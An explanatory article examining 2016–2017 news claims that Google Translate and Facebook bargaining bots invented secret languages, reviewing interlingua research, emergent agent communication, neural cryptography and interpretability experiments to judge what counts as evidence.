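# Media reports of AI systems inventing their own languages, 2016–2017

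## The two news stories and the ideas needed to judge them

In November 2016, news outlets reported that an artificial intelligence system, Google Translate, had invented its own language. In the summer of 2017, they reported the same of two experimental chatbots at Facebook. In each case, the company's researchers had published a real finding. The press used the word "language" for both, although the findings had little in common.

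The Google story began on 22 November 2016, when Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) announced in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that a single model could translate between Korean and Japanese without having seen any Korean–Japanese examples in training. When they plotted numbers from inside the model, sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever language they were in. They took this as "a sign of existence of an interlingua", meaning a representation of meaning shared by all the languages a system handles. A day later, Bayle (2016) wrote in *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language* that the system seemed to have a "secret internal language". By February 2017, the World Economic Forum was reporting in *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language* (2017) that the machine appeared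 to have "constructed its own language".

The Facebook story began in June 2017, when Facebook published a post about chatbots that bargain over a few books, hats and balls. The post was based on a research paper, *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017). In some early runs, two bots had practised on each other and their text had drifted from English into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Facebook mentioned in one sentence of the post that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". On 19 June, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) used the phrase "an entirely new language" but conceded that the result was "mostly gibberish". The tone changed later that summer, when The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that Facebook had abandoned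 an experiment after two programs seemed to chat in "a strange language only they understood".

Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had not shut down. That correction has largely been accepted, but another claim persists. As recently as February 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) dismissed the shutdown story but still said that the bots' shorthand "actually conveyed meaning efficiently". Whether it did is harder to establish than whether the project was shut down, and some background is needed to understand what would count as evidence.

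### Words into numbers and back

Google Translate and the Facebook bots both ran on neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the output. A typical model in Google's experiments had 255 million parameters.

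Engineers split text into tokens before giving it to such a program. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a special marker, such as one for the end of a speaker's turn. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, usually used a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments shared by all the languages. Lewis and colleagues used a smaller vocabulary for their bots and replaced every token that appeared fewer than 20 times in the training text with a single "unknown" token.

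The network then looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Machine Translate's *Word embeddings* gives a toy version with three columns, for "pets", "mammals" and "horns". A dog is 1, 1, 0, a bird is 1, 0, 0 and a deer is 0, 1, 1. The dog's list differs from the bird's in one place and from the deer's in two, so by this crude measure a dog is more like a bird than a deer. A fish gets the same list as a bird, because three columns are too few to tell them apart. Real networks have far more columns (Facebook's bots used 256 for each token of dialogue). Training sets the numbers and nobody labels the columns, so a person who prints out a vector sees only unlabeled decimals.

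As the network processes more text, it combines these vectors into new ones that reflect the text so far. To produce text, it uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In a translation model, one part of the network turns the source sentence into vectors and another part generates the translation from them.

Every network that handles text has words only at its input and output, and works with numbers in between. Networks that handle pictures also use numbers internally. In a 2017 article meant to calm readers, Quartz explained that inside an AI system the idea of an apple is "just a long string of numbers". Numbers that people can't read are normal inside a model and are not a sign that it has invented anything.

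### Learning from examples and learning from a score

Supervised learning trains a model to imitate human examples. Lewis and colleagues paid people to negotiate with each other online and collected 5,808 of their dialogues. The model predicted each next word, and training adjusted its parameters to make the words people had used more probable. Google's model also learned from examples, which were sentences paired with their translations. A model trained this way tends to produce text that looks human because it is trained to match human text.

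In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and is trained to favor the choices that led to higher scores, rather than to copy a model answer. A Facebook bot's score was the value of the items it won in the deal, up to 10 points, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. After a high-scoring dialogue, training made every word the bot had produced more likely in future, including words that had contributed nothing to the score.

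Lewis told Snopes that in the early experiments the team rewarded the bots only for reaching their goal, not for using good English. Under those conditions, a departure from English is easy to explain but hard to interpret. Strange text could appear because words had taken on new functions that helped the bots win points. It could also appear because words had lost their old functions without gaining new ones, since the points for a deal did not depend on grammar.

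Researchers call a trained program that chooses actions, including which words to send, an agent. In some experiments, two agents have to exchange messages to score. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of such work, describes a simple game. One agent, the sender, receives two pictures, say a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The other agent, the receiver, gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, and has to pick the target. If it picks correctly, both agents score.

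At first the symbols have no meaning. A receiver that ignored them would be right half the time, so if the pair is right well over half the time, the symbols must carry some information about the target. But a code can work without much resembling a human vocabulary. Lazaridou and Baroni report a later experiment in which agents trained on photographs then played the game with patches of random visual noise and did nearly as well. Their symbols probably encoded some shallow comparison between the two images, such as which was brighter in a certain spot, and evidently did not stand for "dog" or "car".

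### Three things called a "language"

Arguing about whether any of this deserves the name "language" is not very useful. The linguist Mark Liberman took up the question in June 2017 in a Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, and began by conceding that linguists have no authority over how people use the word. People correctly speak of body language and of machine language, the ones and zeros that control a processor. The problem in 2016 and 2017 was that people used the word for three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

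One is a set of numbers inside a single model, as in Google's finding. The vectors that Schuster and colleagues plotted were an intermediate step in translating a Japanese sentence into Korean, and no other system received them.

The part of a translation model that reads and the part that writes are better described as one network than as a sender and a receiver, because engineers build and train them as one. Lazaridou and Baroni discuss a similar case, in which two networks pass each other vectors instead of symbols. Corrections made during training can then flow straight back from one network into the other, each in effect has access to the other's internal states, and the pair amounts to "a single large network". Discrete symbols break that connection. An agent that receives only symbols cannot access the other's internal numbers and has to learn from the score what the symbols are good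 for. Lazaridou and Baroni consider an experiment truly multi-agent only if it has this bottleneck.

In a code between two agents, one agent has information the other lacks and sends it in a message, which the other then uses. The picture game is an example. Most readers probably took "the bots invented a language" to mean this kind of code, and it is the only one of the three for which the terms "sender" and "receiver" are meaningful.

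Odd text may also carry no message, as Google Translate showed in 2018. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, described how users typed "dog" over and over, told the system that it was Hawaiian, and got ominous English prose in return. The syllable "ag", repeated and labelled as Irish, produced a sentence that put "the tribe of the sons of Gershon" at 150,000 members. Some people on Twitter suspected ghosts or demons, and others suspected that private messages had leaked. A Google spokesperson said that the system had produced nonsense because it was given nonsense. The sentence about Gershon is grammatical and specific, but it contains no message and gives a reader no information about the input.

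The Facebook dialogue might be a code between agents or empty text of this kind. The bots did pass their words to each other, so it could be a code, but that doesn't prove it is one. Liberman thought "language", in its everyday sense, was apparently a reasonable word for whatever the bots had evolved. He also found their dialogue "strikingly reminiscent" of what Google Translate produces when people feed it nonsense.

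### When a message carries information

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for saying that two trained agents communicate. The sender's message must be related to what the sender observes or is about to do, and the receiver must change its beliefs or behaviour after getting the message. Here, this means that information is transferred when the message depends on what the sender knows and the receiver acts differently because of it. "Knows" is shorthand. A Facebook bot knew what a hat was worth to it in the sense that its input included that number and the other bot's did not.

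One flatmate is at home in front of the fridge and the other is in a supermarket. The one at home texts "milk" if the carton is empty and "fine" if it is not. The shopper buys milk only after the first text. Information has passed between them because the text depends on whether the carton is empty and the purchase depends on the text. Any two different messages would work, even "banana" and "banana banana", provided both flatmates used them consistently.

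Now suppose the flatmate at home texts "milk" every day without opening the fridge. The shopper still obeys, but learns nothing about the carton. Or suppose the texts are accurate, but the shopper's phone is off and the shopper buys milk every day anyway. The texts are then informative but have no effect. Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents can end up in this second situation, where the sender's messages reveal what it will do next but the receiver ignores them.

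In both of the broken arrangements there is always milk in the fridge, so somebody who checked only the fridge would wrongly conclude that the texting worked. The same caution applies to the fact that some of the bots' garbled negotiations ended in a deal. Much of the 2017 coverage mentioned this, and The Independent offered it as a hint that there were rules behind the bots' speech. But a deal shows only that the two programs arrived at the same division of the items, not that the words got them there.

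A reader also can't settle the matter from a single text, because "Milk" looks the same whether the sender checked the fridge or wrote it from habit. The reader has to know how the message changes when the contents of the fridge change, and how the shopping changes when the message does. Researchers have formal measures for both, based on this same simple idea.

### What "secret" adds

Many of the headlines also called the language secret, which is a separate claim because a secret has to be kept from somebody. The articles seldom mentioned anyone it was being kept from. In two of them, "secret" meant little more than "hard to read". Bayle supported the phrase "secret internal language" by remarking that the inner processes of neural networks are very hard to describe. HotHardware's *Don't Freak But Google Researchers Discovered Their AI Translation Tool* used "secret language" for an "internal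 self-taught language" that the translation system had developed.

Researchers can build and measure secrecy in the full sense, and they did so in an experiment from October 2016, a month before the Google Translate story. *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016) describes three networks named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice receives a random string of 16, 32 or 64 bits (zeros and ones) and a key, and turns them into a scrambled message. Bob, who has the same key, must recover the original string. Eve sees the scrambled message but not the key, and also tries to recover the string. Alice and Bob's score improves as Bob's errors fall and worsens as Eve's guesses get better.

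In a successful run, Bob's error might be at most 0.05 bits, while Eve did only one or two bits better than random guessing. The researchers also reset Eve and retrained it from scratch five times to find out whether a fresh eavesdropper could break the code. Together, Bob's accuracy and Eve's failure are evidence that the messages carried information and hid it from Eve.

Neither system in the news was trained against an eavesdropper like Eve. Google trained its model to translate well, and Facebook's bots earned points for obtaining hats, books and balls. Neither was rewarded for hiding information from people, and the researchers could print out every word and number at any time. Lewis conceded to Snopes that the bots' text was hard for people to understand, but text can be hard to understand either because it is in code or because it has no meaning.

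## Google's translation model and its "interlingua"

Direct translation among 100 languages would take close to 10,000 separate systems, one for each pair of languages in each direction. If translation instead goes through an interlingua, a shared representation of meaning, each language needs only one way into it and one way out.

The idea of an interlingua is much older than neural translation. Johnson and colleagues call it a classic method and cite a 1958 article about it. They add that most practical systems kept to single pairs of languages because it was too difficult to build one that translated reliably between several. Researchers used to design the interlingua themselves. The suggestion in 2016 was that a neural network had formed one without a designer, as a by-product of an effort to use fewer models. Google supported more than 100 languages, and even translating only into and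 out of English took over 200 models.

### One model for many languages

The model has an encoder, which reads the input sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. An attention mechanism connects them. Johnson and colleagues give the example of translating "Hello, how are you?" into Spanish.

The system puts one extra token in front of the sentence's word pieces. For Spanish, this token is "2es" in angle brackets, short for "to Spanish". The encoder then produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token, which reflects both the token and the text around it. Before the decoder writes each piece of the translation, the attention mechanism gives every encoder vector a weight and adds the vectors up in those proportions:

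c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the encoder's vectors, a₁ to aₙ are weights that sum to 1, and c is the resulting context vector. When the decoder is about to write "Hola", most of the weight might fall on the vector for "Hello". The decoder combines the context vector with a running summary of what it has already written, picks the next word piece, and repeats the process with new weights. Each piece of the translation therefore has its own context vector, and Google later plotted these vectors.

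Some earlier multilingual systems had a separate encoder or decoder for each language. Johnson and colleagues used a single encoder and a single decoder for all languages, so the same parameters processed Portuguese and Korean. Only the extra token indicates the target language, and the source language is not labeled. Even Japanese and Korean text share many word pieces, because numbers, dates and names often appear in the same script.

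This design lets engineers attempt zero-shot translation. Suppose the training data pairs Portuguese sentences with English ones and English sentences with Spanish ones, but never Portuguese with Spanish. An engineer can still enter a Portuguese sentence with the Spanish token in front. The encoder has processed Portuguese before, but the decoder has only written Spanish from English. Whether the model produces a usable Spanish sentence therefore depends largely on how closely the encoder's vectors for Portuguese resemble its vectors for English.

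### How good the untrained translations were

Researchers usually score machine translation with BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation. BLEU calculates the share of the output's words that also occur in the human version, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is too short. People usually report the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

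Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produces "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the machine's six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/12 and its fourth root is about 0.54, so one wrong word lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 54. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set. A good translation that uses different words from the human one also loses points. Scores for different languages are not comparable, so the scores of Google's single-pair models, 44.40 from Portuguese to English and 25.42 from Korean to English, do not mean that the Korean translations were about half as good. BLEU is most useful for comparing systems on the same sentences.

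Johnson and colleagues tested Portuguese-to-Spanish translation with two models trained without any Portuguese–Spanish examples. The first, trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, scored 21.62. The second, trained on both pairs in both directions, scored 24.75. Translating into English first and then into Spanish scored 30.91, and a model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish examples scored 31.50. Zero-shot translation worked, which surprised the team, but translating through English was clearly better.

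The difference between 21.62 and 24.75 was part of the case for an interlingua. The extra training data had Spanish as input and Portuguese as output, the reverse of what the task required, but it still helped. Johnson and colleagues believed this was possible only because the shared model had learned "a form of interlingua". That is a reasonable guess, although a score can't show what happened inside the model.

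Other scores fit the idea of an interlingua less well. Zero-shot translation from Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 achieved by translating through English. The Portuguese–Spanish translations lost between a fifth and a third of the score available through English. If the model had used a fully neutral representation, it should not have mattered much whether the two languages were related. The comparison is loose because the Japanese result came from a larger mix of 12 language pairs.

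Further training on Portuguese–Spanish examples, using about a tenth of the dedicated model's data, closed the gap and brought the four-direction model to 31.77. It was then no longer doing zero-shot translation. Schuster and colleagues reported only that multilingual models were serving 10 of 16 recently launched language pairs, though Google's announcement can give the impression that zero-shot translation was already in everyday use.

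### A map of 9,978 vectors

The team examined the internals of a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, in both directions. They collected 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the model translate each version into the other two. This produced 444 translations, a third of them between Japanese and Korean, a pair absent from the training data. The model generated the translations in a total of 9,978 steps, each with its own context vector.

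The team used a technique called t-SNE to plot the 1,024-dimensional vectors as points in three dimensions. They gave points from the same triple of sentences the same colour, and the colours formed distinct clumps. One clump held the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, with points from English, Japanese and Korean originals. If the source language had been the main influence on the vectors, the points would probably have grouped by language instead.

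The strength of this evidence depends on how t-SNE works. It starts with the points in random positions and moves them as if forces were acting on them. Every point repels every other, and each is also attracted to the points that were its nearest neighbours in the original space. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The method keeps close neighbours together well but preserves almost everything else poorly. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed that the size of a clump and its distance from other clumps can be meaningless, and that clumps can appear even in random data. Wattenberg and Viégas also worked on the Google paper, so the team knew these limits well.

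Google's map is still good evidence that vectors from translations of the same sentence were often near neighbours, whatever the source language. Chance does not explain the clumps, because t-SNE was not given the colours and accidental clumps would have contained a mixture of them.

The map is weaker evidence for a shared representation of meaning. With only 74 sentences, the vectors could have clustered correctly even if they reflected little more than each sentence's topic. The stratosphere sentence also contains the figures 10 and 50, which can look the same in all three languages. A harder test would have included nearly identical sentences, such as the same one with "troposphere" or different heights, to see whether the translations of each formed a separate cluster. A map of this kind also can't show whether the decoder uses the closeness of the vectors. The paper's own claims vary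 in strength. According to the abstract, the analyses hint at a universal interlingua, while according to the conclusion, the models have learned a form of one.

### The Portuguese–Spanish model looked different

The same paper contains a much less tidy map, from the model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. It shows 459 translations from 153 triples of sentences. Some of the zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish lay among the translations the model had been trained to do, but many lay in a region of their own. For those sentences, the model produced Spanish from vectors unlike the ones it used when translating from English.

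Since t-SNE can exaggerate a separation, the team also measured distances in the original 1,024 dimensions. For each sentence, they compared the context vectors of the zero-shot translation with those of a translation in a direction the model had trained on. The two sequences could differ in length, so the team stretched both to the same number of steps and averaged the distance between matching points. The correlation between this distance and the zero-shot translation's BLEU score was −0.42 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), so quality tended to fall as distance grew.

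This result only partly supports the interlingua hypothesis. If a shared representation made zero-shot translation work, sentences whose vectors were further from it should have been translated worse, and they were. But many sentences had vectors far from it, which counts against a fully shared representation. The relationship was also moderate, since a correlation of −0.42 means that distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. The model seems to have had a representation that was shared for some sentences but not others.

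### Mixing languages

Johnson and colleagues also tried mixing languages in the model's input and output. For the input test, they gave a model trained on Japanese to English and Korean to English a sentence that began in Japanese and finished in Korean. It correctly produced "I am a student of Tokyo University", although its training data contained no such mixtures. This is modest support for shared encoding. The team noted that it was easy to find mixed sentences that the model translated badly, sometimes by copying part of the input.

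At the output end, they blended the tokens that name the target language. Since the model works with these tokens as vectors, one can feed in a weighted average of the Japanese and Korean ones:

(1 − w) × Japanese + w × Korean

The model should write Japanese at w = 0 and Korean at w = 1. The output usually switched from one language to the other at around w = 0.5, without producing the intermediate language one might expect, which the team jokingly named "Japarean". Occasionally it switched in the middle of a sentence. At w = 0.58, one sentence opened with a jumble of Japanese and Korean and continued in Korean, and at 0.60 it was all Korean, in an unnatural order. When the model blended Russian and Belarusian, the output passed through Ukrainian between the two.

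The team suggested that the decoder had learned the word patterns of each language too well to mix them easily. They also thought that the token's influence faded as the sentence went on, so the words already written determined the language of the rest. The experiment provides little evidence about the context vectors, because it blended the instruction about which language to write and did not alter the meaning. But it is relevant to headlines about the machine having its own language, because the model produced existing languages or fragments of them when the instruction blended two languages.

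### What a shared representation would have to do

An interlingua in the strict sense would make the source language irrelevant once the encoder had finished. Researchers can test for this by measuring whether a sentence and its translation have similar vectors in the full space while unrelated sentences do not. They can also check whether zero-shot translation matches translation through English. A third test is to insert vectors produced from one language into a run on another and see whether the output changes to express the inserted meaning. This is the most direct test because it shows what the rest of the network does with the vectors. Similarity alone might be a side effect that the decoder never uses.

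Google researchers, including Melvin Johnson, returned to the question in 2019. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a model with one shared encoder and decoder to translate between English and French and between English and German, then tested it between French and German. Its direct translations were so much worse than translations made through English that the researchers called the zero-shot output unusable.

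Zero-shot translation scored lower in large part because the model often wrote in the wrong language. When the target was French, only 60% of its sentences were in French; 25% were in German and 14% in English. This makes it harder to infer how the model represents meaning from its scores, because a model could represent a sentence in a language-neutral way and still get a very low BLEU score for writing it in English. The team therefore rescored only the sentences in the right language. This removed most of the gap, but zero-shot translation still trailed by 0.5 BLEU in one direction and 2.7 in the other.

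Arivazhagan and colleagues also compared the vectors directly. For 100 sentences in all three languages, they computed the cosine distance between matching context vectors, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is zero when they point the same way. The distance shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Sharing all the parameters had brought the languages closer together without making their vectors interchangeable. The researchers point out that ordinary training doesn't require interchangeable vectors, since a large enough model can use different parts of its capacity for different languages and still do well on every pair in its training data.

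So they added the requirement. In addition to the usual training objective, the model now incurred a cost whenever an English sentence and its French or German translation had dissimilar encoder vectors. In another version, a second network tried to tell English vectors from the rest, and the encoder's training made this harder. Either method brought zero-shot translation level with translation through English:

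| BLEU score | German to French | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Through English | 26.25 | 20.18 |
| Zero-shot, ordinary training | 17.00 | 11.84 |
| Zero-shot, cost for dissimilar vectors | 25.85 | 20.18 |
| Zero-shot, second network | 26.00 | 20.39 |

Scores on the trained pairs hardly changed. The experiment is the best evidence from translation models that similar vectors matter for zero-shot translation, since the team changed the similarity deliberately and the translations improved. It also weakens the original claim, because if ordinary training had already produced a full interlingua, the extra loss term would have made little difference.

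*Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the wrong-language problem. If every Spanish sentence in the training data has an English translation, a model can learn to produce English whenever the input is Spanish and ignore the token that names the output language. Gu and colleagues tracked this by measuring the mutual information between the input and output languages, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Ideally it is zero, because the token alone should determine the output language. In their experiments it tended to rise during training, and zero-shot scores fell as it rose. They addressed the problem by first training the decoder to write in the language named by the token without a source sentence, or by having models generate artificial examples for the missing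 language pairs. These methods raised zero-shot scores by 4 to 22 BLEU points.

A larger study, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta et al., 2019), compared a translation model's vectors for the same sentences in 103 languages. It used a statistical method that finds directions in which two sets of vectors vary together, which can reveal common structure even when the individual numbers differ. The encoder's vectors grouped by linguistic similarity. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that they also depended on the language the model was translating into. In a strict interlingua, the vectors would depend on neither the source language nor the target language.

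Grouping by meaning and grouping by language are compatible, however. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports on the encoder of NLLB-200, a later translation model, across 135 languages and 101 basic concepts. Its vectors were approximately sums:

vector = overall average + concept + language + remainder

The vector for a Finnish word meaning "water", for example, would contain one part common to words for water in every language and another common to Finnish words. Words on a map could then cluster by meaning or by language, depending on which part varied more among them. On this account, the vectors combine a shared representation of meaning with information about the language.

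### Swapping vectors between languages

Most recent transplant experiments use large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next token in ordinary text and learn to translate in the process. These models differ from Google's 2016 system in design and training, so the results can't establish what happened inside that system, but they show what stronger evidence looks like.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, copies a vector from one of its layers (the successive stages of processing), and pastes it into the same layer during a run on another prompt. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector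 at the end of the first prompt into the second. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with the Chinese for "lemon". From about layer 12 it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon", so the copied vector had changed the language but not the concept. From about layer 17 it answered "libro", the Italian for "book".

The researchers could also change the concept alone, by copying vectors from the position of the word to be translated. They then averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts with five different input languages and five different output languages. If the model stored each concept only in language-specific forms, the average should have been useless. Instead, it made the correct Chinese word more likely than a vector from a single language pair did. Averaging over different prompts in one language pair brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining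 languages. The effect also appeared in several other models. The words tested were all simple, mostly for things that can be drawn.

The apparent improvement may be partly an illusion. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran similar swaps with 256 pairs of nouns on 26 snapshots taken during the training of EuroLLM, a small multilingual model. They averaged over up to 42 language pairs, excluding English and both test languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the transplanted noun at least as accurately as it translated that noun normally, even early in training. But when they read the outputs, they found that some of the gains did not come from better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the transplant, the model might answer "avocado" when the answer key had "attorney". Averaging over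 languages that don't share this ambiguity removed the "avocado" meaning, which raised the score. The transplants still show that the model can use a concept vector from other languages, which is what matters for an interlingua.

In 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, described a case slightly more complex than single words. The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked across languages, as did changing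 the output language. The synonym swap changed the answer only when the researchers raised the features to about four times their normal activity.

The same researchers measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Paragraphs and their translations shared the most features in the middle layers, and shared more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The researchers concluded that the model has multilingual features but English is its default output.

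Qian and Scherrer (2026) showed in *Language Defaults Before Content* that even a successful transplant can be misleading. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as from Hindi, and badly in another, such as from Kashmiri, and copied a vector from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also copied vectors from good translations of unrelated sentences. They scored the results with chrF++, which resembles BLEU but also counts matching sequences of letters.

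In Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, patching at layer 16 in runs headed for a language other than English switched many of the outputs to English and raised the score against the correct English translation by 28.5 points. Vectors from unrelated sentences produced the same rise, so the patched vector supplied an instruction to write English and nothing about the sentence. The right sentence's vector began to do distinctly better at layer 17. When both runs were already headed for English, its advantage over an unrelated vector rose from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. In two other models, the switch to English also came just before the content.

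The contrast was starker in a multiple-choice reading test. The model had answered only 10% of the selected questions correctly in the weaker language. With a vector from the same question in the stronger language, its accuracy rose to 71% at layer 17 and 87% by the last layers. With a vector from a different question, it was about 26%, roughly what guessing would give. However, the transplanted vector came from the point where the model was about to answer, so it could have carried little more than the choice of A, B, C or D, rather than an understanding of the passage.

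Researchers are still studying how much of a model's processing is common to all its languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that four models used shared mechanisms for grammar across fifteen languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found only partial sharing in how models make verbs agree with their subjects, with substantial overlap among languages that mark agreement explicitly. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that adding vectors for particular concepts to models' internal states had real but limited effects, which varied by language pair.

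## Agents that did invent a working code in 2017

In June 2017, the month of Facebook's post about its bargaining bots, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, by Kottur, Moura and colleagues, described two agents that invented a code and used it with each other. The agents began with symbols that meant nothing and learned to win a game that requires an exchange of information. Google's model had no separate sender and receiver, so its results have no bearing on whether two programs can do this.

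### Task & Talk

The game, Task & Talk, uses 64 objects. Each has one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent, the answerer, receives an object, say a green dotted square. The other, the questioner, receives a task, which names two of the three attributes in a certain order, say colour and then shape. Neither agent can see what the other has received.

A game lasts two rounds. In each round the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. After the second round, the questioner must name the two values, in this case "green, square". Both agents gain 1 point if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning on 80% of the objects and kept the rest for testing. They tried three versions of the game, and the agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in all three.

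That score alone shows that information passed from the answerer to the questioner. Two attributes with four values each make 16 possible answers, so a questioner that guessed at random would be right about 6% of the time. The questioner gets information about the object only from the answerer's symbols, so to be right every time, it must receive different symbols for different correct answers and change its guess accordingly. Picking one of 16 equally likely possibilities takes 4 bits, so the two replies together had to supply at least 4 bits about the object.

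The questioner can't succeed by always giving the same answer, because there are 16 possible answers and the right one keeps changing. Memorising the training objects doesn't help either, because the questioner never sees which object has been chosen.

Whether the questions mattered too depends on the size of the vocabulary. With 64 symbols, the answerer can send 64 × 64 = 4,096 different pairs of replies, more than enough to identify any object without listening to a question. Even 12 symbols give 144 pairs. But four symbols give only 16 pairs for 64 objects. Suppose an answerer with four symbols ignored the questions and always reported colour and shape. The questioner would be right on the third of tasks that ask for those two attributes, and on the others it would have to guess one of four styles:

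1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

No other scheme that ignores the questions does noticeably better. A perfect score with four symbols therefore proves that information travelled in both directions.

### Three vocabularies and three codes

In the version with 64 symbols for each agent, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. For example, the pairs 14–31 and 40–1 both stood for a red filled triangle. The agents had no agreed codes for the objects held back for testing, and they got both values right for only 25.6% of those objects. This was still about four times the rate expected from guessing, so the codes may not have been entirely arbitrary.

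The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, enough for one per attribute and one per value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, with X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. Its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer's two replies together identified one of the 16 possible combinations. Its second reply meant nothing on its own, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks. Success on the unseen objects rose to 38.5%.

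In the last version, the answerer had only four symbols, and the researchers erased its memory between rounds. It then had no way to distinguish the first question from the second, so each question symbol needed the same meaning in both rounds. X now meant colour, Y meant shape and Z meant style. After X, the replies 1 to 4 meant blue, purple, green and red. After Y, they meant triangle, square, circle and star. For a red square, when the task was to find shape and then colour, the questioner sent Y and received 2, then sent X and received 4.

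Anyone with this small dictionary can predict the dialogue for an object the agents have never seen. The agents got 74.4% of these unseen objects right. When they failed, the questioner had usually asked the right questions and the answerer had given a wrong reply, such as the wrong colour.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Training objects | Unseen objects, both values right | Unseen objects, at least one right |
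|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

The column for training objects is the evidence that the agents passed information to each other, and its values are the same in all three versions. The columns for unseen objects measure whether the code has reusable parts. A code without reusable parts is harder for people to read and breaks down on new objects, but it still works on the objects the agents trained with.

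Kottur and colleagues also traced when each symbol acquired its final meaning in the last version. Most of the meanings settled over about 25 epochs of training, as accuracy climbed from 40% to 80%. The style-then-colour task got its own opening symbol only around epoch 170, and the agents reached a perfect score right afterwards. For tasks involving shape and colour, the questioner always asked about shape first, then put the values in the required order at the end.

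### Symbols for places and actions

The paper was partly a reply to reports that agents had invented readable languages without human help. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) had made one of these reports three months earlier. Its agents moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal made up of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should carry it out. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, but the blue agent could not see that goal. At every step, each agent could send all the others one of 20 symbols with no preset meaning. All the agents shared one reward.

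The agents developed separate symbols for landmark colours, for actions and, in worlds with three agents, for each other. They usually sent the symbol for "go to" first, so that the listener could set off towards the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit. When the world contained only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it.

The average test score was −0.920 without symbols and −0.392 with them, where higher is better. During training, a smoothed version of the symbols let corrections pass back from listener to speaker, much as they would inside one network. The agents did almost as well in testing, when they had only the discrete symbols.

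These agents could move as well as send messages, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues consider success an adequate measure of communication in games where agents only send and receive signals. When agents also act on the world, a higher score after the researchers add a communication channel still shows that the agents are using it. But if one training method scores higher than another, its agents may be moving better rather than sending better messages.

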